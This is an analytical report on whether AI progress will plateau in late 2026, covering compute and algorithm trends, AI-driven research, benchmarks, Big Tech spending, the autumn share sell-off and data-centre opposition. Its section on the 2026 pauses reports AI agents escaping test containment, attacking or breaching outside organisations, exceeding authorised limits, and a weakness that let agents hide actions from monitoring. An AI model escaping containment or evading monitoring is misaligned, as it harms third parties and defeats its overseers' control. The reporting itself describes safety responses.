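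Their figures also allow an estimate of what happens if only the growth in compute slows. On Epoch AI's combined index, the Capabilities Index, a model gains about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

| Case | Growth of compute per year | Growth from algorithms per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 4-fold | 3-fold | 16 |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 9 |
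| Both slow, as Whitfill's model implies | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 4 |

The first row is close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch AI has measured recently. The other two rows are slowdowns, not stalls, in the OECD's terms.

Which of the two is closer to the truth depends on whether better algorithms need more computing power. A study by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues regard as conclusive, found that algorithms have improved mostly in ways that help at large scale, by about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If that continues, a company that stopped buying chips would gradually get less from its researchers' ideas. One reader of Nesov's essay guessed that if companies froze both computing power and hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

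Developers can also use more compute when a model is answering questions. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers does better on hard problems, though its loss stays the same. A model can also try a problem several times. If it solves a problem on 10 per cent of attempts, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds 88 per cent of the time. The user pays for all 20, and they are useful only if someone can recognise the right answer, as with a program that has to pass tests.

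Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt. The model tries many problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Nesov doubted in 2025 that this adds much. He cited an experiment in which the trained models did better than their originals when each had one attempt, but the originals overtook them at some point between 8 and 400 attempts. The training seemed to bring out abilities that the original models already had. Pachocki now describes OpenAI's methods in much the same way, saying that pre-training, the first stage of training, creates the abilities and later stages draw them out. If both are right, reinforcement learning can't make up for stalled pre-training indefinitely.

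### AI doing AI research

The most important possible counterforce to a slowdown is AI that improves AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even with no additional staff or compute. In simplified form, their condition is

r × x × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. They put both at threefold a year, so r is 1. The unknown x is the extra research effort that one more point on the Capabilities Index provides, and 6.5 converts better algorithms into index points. If algorithms improve by 1 per cent, the next model gains 0.065 points. If each point adds 15.4 per cent to research effort, that gain raises effort by 1 per cent, which improves the algorithms by another 1 per cent, and so on. The threshold for x is therefore about 15 per cent per point.

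Staff at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. The benefit had been close to nothing in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points puts x, the gain per point, at about 9 per cent, which is below the threshold. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is exaggerated, and if the true gain were twofold, x would be only about 4 per cent.

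But the threshold is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is the highest estimate, then r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent would exceed it. The result is therefore best read as "probably not yet". Cunningham and colleagues also expect x to rise as models improve.

They describe how such an acceleration could end in a new plateau. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total cost to 55 per cent of what it was, and even making it infinitely efficient cuts the total only to 50 per cent. Progress would speed up briefly and then depend on improving the other part. AI will probably help most with work that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, and less with ideas for new kinds of model. Progress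 in programming and mathematics could therefore accelerate while progress in other abilities doesn't.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The investigators found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which is evidence against the strict proportionality in Whitfill's model. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which mostly assisted human researchers, and saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

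There are good reasons for caution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The doubling is clear only if one counts models Anthropic has not released. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

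Anthropic's staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Even this increase would reach 15 per cent per point only if the model scored less than 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 already scored 16 points above it, and Anthropic has trained several stronger models since.

Fast progress also doesn't prove that AI is causing it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number, like the reproduction number of an epidemic, for whether improvements grow (above 1) or die away (below 1) from one generation of models to the next. A field can advance rapidly with a number below 1 if people keep adding money and chips. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices progress accelerating.

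### Earlier claims that progress had stopped

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that making models larger would not make them truthful or good at reasoning, and that researchers needed to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Marcus was right that larger models would still produce confident-sounding falsehoods, but wrong if he meant that they would stop becoming more useful.

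More specific claims came in November 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and its competitors were getting smaller gains from pre-training than they had expected. OpenAI later released its disappointing model as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's new figures partly support these reports. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pre-training loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. GPT-4 alone accounted for about 0.08, most of the total fall in that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise sees little gain in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025.

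Yet the best models kept improving during that period, because developers had turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Companies also had commercial reasons to release smaller, cheaper models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, so slow progress in the models they sold doesn't prove that making models larger had stopped improving them.

Pre-training recovered in February 2026, and OpenAI's loss has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this as confirmation that the method never reached its limit. Under the scaling law, steadily growing compute should bring smaller and smaller falls in loss, so OpenAI must have increased compute abruptly, found better methods, or both. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company mainly credits long-term research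 and investment in compute, and automation only in part. The figures cover less than a year of fast progress on one company's code, and losses are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently.

Twelve days before OpenAI published them, Stanford University's AI100 project, a hundred-year study of AI, released a report that found scaling was running into limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. The timing was unlucky, but the claim could still prove right. In the earlier episodes, a slowdown in one method did not slow the field for long because companies, unlike neural network researchers in 1969, had the money and staff to try several others at once.

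### Where the measurements stand in late 2026

The best score on Epoch AI's index has not plateaued. It rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since late 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year. This growth is fast but steady, and the released models alone are weak evidence of the acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic.

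ARC-AGI-3, a test that was meant to stay difficult, consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63 per cent in September. With additional software that OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day, about six months after the test's release.

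METR's time horizons have also reached the limit of what its tasks can measure. They grew from about 3.6 hours for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, much faster than the earlier rate of doubling every seven months. The following month, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours", because its collection contains too few longer tasks. The measure therefore can't show whether progress stops or speeds up from here.

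Open research problems have no such ceiling. *AI #196*, Mowshowitz's newsletter for late November 2026, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. If the proof is correct, AI has already done what Sevilla and Edelman thought possible within five years.

Data from ordinary work suggest much shorter time horizons than tests do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by Ramez Naam, who writes on technology trends, compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam finds that, at 80 per cent success, time horizons estimated from the Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's, and that the gap is growing. The two kinds of estimate aren't fully comparable,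 because test tasks are tidier than real ones and people may give AI mainly the jobs they find difficult. But a gap that large means that ability on tests could keep rising for years while the length of job that people can safely hand over grows much more slowly.

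## Large AI models: spending, revenue and the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Training runs can keep growing only while somebody pays for the chips, power and buildings. The largest technology firms used to pay mostly with cash from their businesses. In 2026 their spending exceeded that cash, so the boom now depends more on lenders and shareholders. Many shareholders began selling their shares in October.

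### What the largest firms spend

Five firms planned capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This spending would reduce their free cash flow, which is the cash a firm's operations generate minus its capital spending.

| Firm | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
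| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | up to $88 billion | Negative |

These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, which the firms don't consistently report separately. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reviews company filings for five firms, with Oracle in place of SpaceX. These five spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. The latest quarter's spending was $31.8 billion more than their operations generated.

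Even before the autumn, analysts expected the gap to widen. Forecasts for the same five firms, in a July Reuters analysis carried by Khaleej Times, *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026), showed their yearly operating cash flow rising by about $340 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their capital spending by about $534 billion, or $1.57 of extra spending for each extra dollar of cash flow. The rating agency S&P expects six large firms to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

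Debt is only part of what the firms owe. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) reports an estimate by Moody's, another rating agency, that five of them had about $770 billion of adjusted debt in mid-2026. They also had $2.8 trillion of commitments, mostly not counted in that figure, including about $1 trillion in data-centre leases that had not yet begun. Moody's thinks most of the firms can take on more debt.

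### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) takes the figure from the company's prospectus. The prospectus also gives an operating profit of $1.6 billion, adjusted to leave out some costs, after a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier.

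OpenAI has lower revenue and far larger losses. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50 per cent on the second, and its adjusted operating margin improved from −150 to −109 per cent, according to 杨 (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. Its adjusted operating loss still rose, from about $10 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third.

Reports of OpenAI's annualized revenue differ. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion. In October Reuters reported that it had reached $50 billion for September, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. OpenAI calculates the figure by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent product usage, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets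 in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The figure therefore depends partly on which days count as recent.

The quarterly revenue fits $50 billion much better:

1. If revenue grew steadily and totalled $10 billion over the quarter, September brought in about $3.8 billion. That is $45 billion a year, and the rate at the end of the month would be a little higher.
2. A rate of $70 billion means $5.8 billion in September. July and August together would then have brought in only $4.2 billion, less than two average months of the second quarter, before revenue nearly tripled.

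OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also said in November that the company ended the third quarter with close to $50 billion. The higher figure might be a projection from a few busy days after the launch of GPT-6, but $50 billion is better supported.

The Journal's sources said OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its internal outlook for the quarter. They blamed this mostly on the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. Revenue had been flat for only two months, but OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualized revenue.

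### Gartner's $8.5 trillion

ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Gartner calculates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12 per cent return. It forecasts revenue of at most $3.6 trillion, at least $4.9 trillion less than they need.

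Adding 12 per cent to $7 trillion gives $7.84 trillion, which is close to the first figure and leaves about $0.66 trillion for financing. If Gartner calculated it that way, electricity, staff and other running costs would raise the requirement. Gartner also expects firms that own significant infrastructure to earn less than half of AI revenue, because many AI companies rent their computers. But those companies pay much of their revenue to the owners as rent, so the owners' share is hard to determine.

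Whether AI revenue will be sufficient depends on how fast it grows. If it is $300 billion in 2026, a figure chosen for illustration, growth of 50 per cent a year would produce a total of $3.7 trillion over the next four years, close to Gartner's forecast. If revenue doubled every year, the total would be $9 trillion, more than enough. Anthropic has grown much faster than that and OpenAI has just stopped growing, so we can't tell from either company's record which rate to use. Gartner expects revenue to reach the required level in 2032 at the earliest. That would be too late for many lenders, and Gartner predicts trillions of dollars in write-downs.

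### One circular deal, step by step

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer uses to buy the supplier's products. An agreement that Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced in November 2025 works like this:

1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.
2. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.
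3. Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips to provide that computing.
4. Microsoft and Nvidia record the sales as revenue, and both own shares in Anthropic that become more valuable as it grows.

The investments could pay for at most half of the $30 billion, so Anthropic must get the rest from customers or other investors. If Nvidia's whole $10 billion came back as chip orders, the deal would cost Nvidia only about $2.5 billion, the cost of making the chips, because it keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs.

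Anthropic gets real computers and has paying users. The danger is that the suppliers' sales growth partly reflects their own money, and that one failure could hurt them in two ways. If Anthropic failed, Nvidia would lose both an investment and a source of orders. The ties have since grown, because Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies due to buy another $26 billion of shares privately when Anthropic went public.

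### October to December 2026

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on 6 October. In mid-October analysts at Barclays downgraded three makers of computer equipment, arguing that their strong sales were due more to high component prices than to business demand for AI. Dell's shares fell 11 per cent in a day, though they had more than quadrupled over the previous year.

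Results at the end of October showed how much cash the largest firms were using. On 30 October the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell 2.9 per cent, partly because of a weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value that day. The midterm elections in early November, in which voters backed limits on data centres, triggered another sell-off. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent and that the Nasdaq fell at least 10 per cent from its high, which is known as a correction.

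Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a board investigation into his conduct. Nvidia's shares dropped about 10 per cent before the market opened, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, fell almost 14 per cent. Shares in two of Nvidia's competitors, AMD and Broadcom, rose slightly, according to Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026). Investors were therefore reacting partly to Nvidia's troubles and not only to doubts about AI.

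Five days later Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103 per cent more than a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, more than the roughly $125 billion analysts had expected, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in the largest initial public offering in history. It sold 956 million shares at $83 each and its founders sold 23 million more, together worth about $81 billion. Private sales of $26 billion brought the total to $107 billion. The shares opened at $111.50, ended the first day at $97.17, and fell to $88.91 on the second.

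That second day was also close to the market's low point. Fakti.bg (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the S&P 500 was 11.6 per cent below its October record and Nvidia was 48 per cent below its peak. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to TheWrap's *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO After Scandal-Plagued Exit*, and the market recovered somewhat.

It fell again on 4 December, after the report about OpenAI's revenue and news that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late. Nvidia fell 7.8 per cent and Oracle 9.5 per cent, according to *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. *NVIDIA Delays Quarterly Filing Following Internal Review* (2026) records that the company had found weaknesses in its financial controls but said they had caused no misstatements in its earlier accounts.

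Most American shares rose that day, according to an Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). The S&P 500 ended about 7 per cent below its October record but almost 7 per cent up for the year, and an index of chip companies was still up 32 per cent. Investors had become choosier about AI companies but had not abandoned them all. Anthropic's shares had briefly traded below $83, but they closed at about $120 on 3 December, 45 per cent above that price, and gained another 4 per cent the next day.

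### Have the firms cut their plans for 2027?

None of the largest firms appears to have announced a cut in its 2027 spending by early December. Alphabet expects a "significant" rise, and Oracle plans $90 billion to $95 billion for the financial year that ends in May 2027, up from $55.7 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). The German investor analysis *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive has announced spending clearly above this year's $220 billion. Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 from about $190 billion to about $170 billion, but it was the only large spender with cash to spare.

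In Bank of America's November survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16 per cent wanted companies in general to increase capital spending.

### From share prices to training runs

When a company's share price falls, it keeps the money it has but must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount again. The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* reports that OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and later $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Raising $10 billion takes about 0.7 per cent of the company at the first valuation and 0.8 per cent at the second. The $10 billion cut in the amount sought matters more than this difference, because that money would pay for about 40 per cent of a large training system of 2026, by Nesov's estimate of its cost.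 OpenAI could still buy such a system, as it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

When interest rates rise, borrowers must likewise either spend more or buy less. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for chips that last five years. The chips lose $2 billion of value a year, and first-year interest is $600 million at 6 per cent or $900 million at 9 per cent. The higher rate raises the first-year cost from $2.6 billion to $2.9 billion, so the same budget pays for about 10 per cent fewer chips. Being refused a loan altogether would hurt the company much more. Oracle, CoreWeave and OpenAI are more exposed to that risk than Microsoft because they rely on outside money. Some of the pressure on borrowers is unrelated to AI. The American government was paying about 5 per cent on ten-year debt in early December, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that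 month.

Fewer chips then mean smaller training runs, but a single cut would do limited damage. At the rates given earlier for Epoch AI's index, 15 points for tenfold compute and 14 points a year, the losses would be:

| Training run compared with plan | Index points lost | Delay at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent smaller | 0.7 | under 3 weeks |
| Half the size | 4.5 | about 4 months |
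| One-tenth the size | 15 | about 13 months |

A lasting slowdown in compute growth would do far more damage, but companies have already ordered much of the hardware they will install in 2027, so a plateau caused by this autumn's sell-off would be hard to see before 2028.

### How often do such booms end in a crash?

In *Bubbles for Fama* (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested the economist Eugene Fama's argument that nobody can reliably identify a bubble before it bursts. They identified every case from 1926 to 2014 in which, over two years, an American industry's shares had at least doubled and had beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to have risen at least 50 per cent over five years. They defined a crash as a fall of 40 per cent or more within the next two years.

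They found 40 such booms, of which 21 crashed. The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the boom:

| Gain over the market in two years | Share that crashed |
|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | 14% |
| At least 50 points | 20% |
| At least 100 points | 53% |
| At least 150 points | 80% |

Fama was still partly right. Returns after the 40 booms were not unusually low on average, because the industries that kept rising offset those that crashed. Even in the 21 that crashed, prices typically rose about another 30 per cent over roughly six months before peaking, so someone who sold at the first warning would often have missed further gains.

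The 53 per cent is based on only 40 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 68 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because several booms happened in related industries at the same time. Volatile prices and companies selling many new shares were among the features that made a crash more likely. The two largest share sales in history, SpaceX's and Anthropic's, took place in 2026. Semiconductor shares doubled and then fell 43 per cent by late November, according to Fakti.bg. That fall is deep enough to count as a crash if the shares had first outperformed the market by enough to count as a boom. But *Bubbles for Fama* concerns share prices, and an industry's products can keep improving after its shares collapse.

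### Sold-out computers and unused fibre

The best evidence against a spending bubble is that customers are using the computers. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November that the company was "largely sold out through 2027". *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that prices for CoreWeave's older Nvidia chips rose 30 to 50 per cent in one quarter. Oracle kept its AI chips busy 97.9 per cent of the time and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20 per cent higher. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39 per cent in a year, and Google's doubled. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to cut the AI budget, though they answered between May and July, before the sell-off.

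Even when data centres are full, their customers may not be able to keep paying. Some of the largest customers, above all OpenAI, pay partly with investors' money. If that money ran out, computers that are now scarce could quickly become plentiful.

Telecommunications companies did have a glut when their shares crashed. In the late 1990s they laid enormous amounts of optical fibre, and some executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly thirteenfold a year. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman of AT&T found that it was only about doubling each year. Even that rapid growth was far too slow for what the companies had built, and after the crash less than 5 per cent of long-distance fibre was estimated to be in use. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers money to buy their products, much as Nvidia now invests in its customers, and lost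 heavily when those customers failed.

The Nasdaq fell 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, went bankrupt in January 2002. A Singaporean company bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million the following year, and the network kept running. Internet use grew throughout, and later companies benefited from cheap capacity that earlier companies' shareholders had paid for.

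AI chips left over from a crash would be less useful than leftover fibre-optic cable. A cable can last for decades, and new equipment at its ends lets it carry more data, whereas a chip becomes uneconomic within several years as better ones appear. The rising price of older chips shows that they stay worth using for longer in a shortage, but a crash would probably end the shortage. Buildings and power connections would keep their value longer than chips, and a new owner could keep running models that a failed laboratory had trained.

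The telecommunications crash harmed research more than it harmed the networks. Lucent owned Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor. By 2003 Lucent had shrunk from more than 100,000 employees to about 35,000, partly by selling divisions, and the laboratories had shrunk too.

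## Slowing by choice: company pauses, law and opposition to data centres

Most earlier declines began when funders were disappointed with AI. Two other reasons to slow down appeared in 2026. AI companies stopped some training because their models kept breaking out of the systems meant to contain them, and many American voters tried to stop data centres from being built.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out actions on a computer) broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. At the end of the month Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, described its own pause.

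| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Most training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
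| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2, by the end of November |

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents reached the live internet during these trials. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training.

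OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what testers had authorised. Customers waited at most about two months for its successor. Anthropic's pause is probably over too, because the company said it would last weeks and has since released new models. However, a release is weak evidence of what a company is training next.

None of these pauses has visibly changed the rate of progress. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to about 25 days. Even if all its progress had stopped for that long, it would have fallen only about one point behind on Epoch AI's index, at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A difference that small is hard to detect when scores appear only with each new model. A six-month stop across the industry would mean about seven points less progress, nearly the gap between o1 and GPT-5.

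These pauses were also for repairs, and the companies restarted once they thought the repairs were good enough. When one company stops and the others continue, the best available model is delayed by at most that company's lead. A longer slowdown would therefore need several companies to act together.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay he published on 12 September. He wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, and he proposed three steps:

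1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. The companies coordinate how fast they advance.
3. Governments cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, posted "Dario is right". Employees of AI companies have also called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

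Outside evaluators can find problems that a company has missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Evaluation alone doesn't slow development. The second step, an agreed slowdown, would do so but is much harder. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, and each gains by quietly continuing. An agreed slowdown would also protect whichever company was ahead when it began. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion of computing commitments, so it has not planned its own business around a long slowdown.

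President Trump rejected the idea. He promised never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His example supports letting each company decide for itself, but that works only if companies notice danger in time, and OpenAI discovered the July attack after it had happened.

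### Opposition to data centres

Towns and states can't easily regulate how a company trains a model, but they control land, water and electricity connections. Citi, a bank, counted almost no American bans and pauses on data centres in mid-2025, about 20 that December, more than 300 by June 2026 and more than 500 by October (Kollmann 2026, *From Micron to AMD, AI Stocks Crater*). New York announced a one-year moratorium in July, which industry supporters feared other states would copy (Long and Webb 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and pollution from gas generators.

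Construction nevertheless sped up for much of this time. Capacity under construction in the United States rose 48 per cent between December and June, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

Texas, the largest market for planned data centres, had two separate pauses, as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains. On 3 August the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving new connections for those of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. Some construction permits still went through, and the regulator shut down its automated filing system after campaigners noticed, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits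 for data centers* (2026).

The permit pause ended in mid-November, but at the end of the month there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's audit reports were due on 10 December, and regulators planned to discuss them a week later.

The pause held up much less construction than the number of applications suggests. Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, reports requests for an estimated 474 gigawatts (GW), about five times the most electricity the Texas grid has ever supplied at once. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, which they may never build. In September ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, placed only 66 GW in its top tier and excluded 302 GW from its first group study.

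### What the November elections changed

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from the Republicans. Voters also approved nearly all the local data-centre restrictions on the ballot. Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*, counts 41 measures in ten states, with one defeat for opponents of data centres. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a different count of 44 approved restrictions and names the exception as Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

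It is less clear how many people chose a candidate because of data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, cites an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called them a major factor. According to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), they were not among the top issues for most voters. Both can be true, because a voter can name many major factors.

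Investors feared a sharp slowdown, and AI shares fell steeply two days after the vote. CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans* reports an estimate by the bank UBS of the capacity at risk. Thomas (2026) added up all the plans in nine states whose governors support a pause in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. However, he wrote that the results did not mean the end of the boom. The energy research firm Rystad Energy forecast actual delays in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), and its figures are far lower.

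| Estimate | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 41% of planned capacity | Everything planned in the nine states |
| UBS | About 30% of the capacity expected to open in 2028 | Capacity that pauses might affect |
| Rystad Energy | About 3 GW of the 121 GW expected in 2027–2030 | Delay if Texas stops permits again until September 2027 |
| Rystad Energy | Over 10 GW of the same 121 GW | Delay if the pauses last another year |

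Rystad's figures are lower mainly because it leaves out projects it never expected anyone to build. About half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is under construction or has a roof on, and only 16 per cent of the capacity Rystad expects still needs approval. The new governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on new data-centre permits but doesn't think she can stop approved projects, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Slow construction already delays nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028.

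*Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reported an earlier, much higher estimate for Texas in August, from the research firm BNEF. That estimate concerned the grid audit, not the permits, so it doesn't directly contradict Rystad's 3 GW. If ERCOT's pause lasted for years, Rystad's forecast would probably be too low.

In Rystad's scenario of longer pauses, the United States would have about 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. If computing power were also 4 per cent lower, the loss would be about 0.3 points on Epoch AI's index, or a week of progress at the recent pace. The actual loss would be larger, because the unbuilt data centres would have held the newest and most efficient chips, but it would still be measured in weeks.

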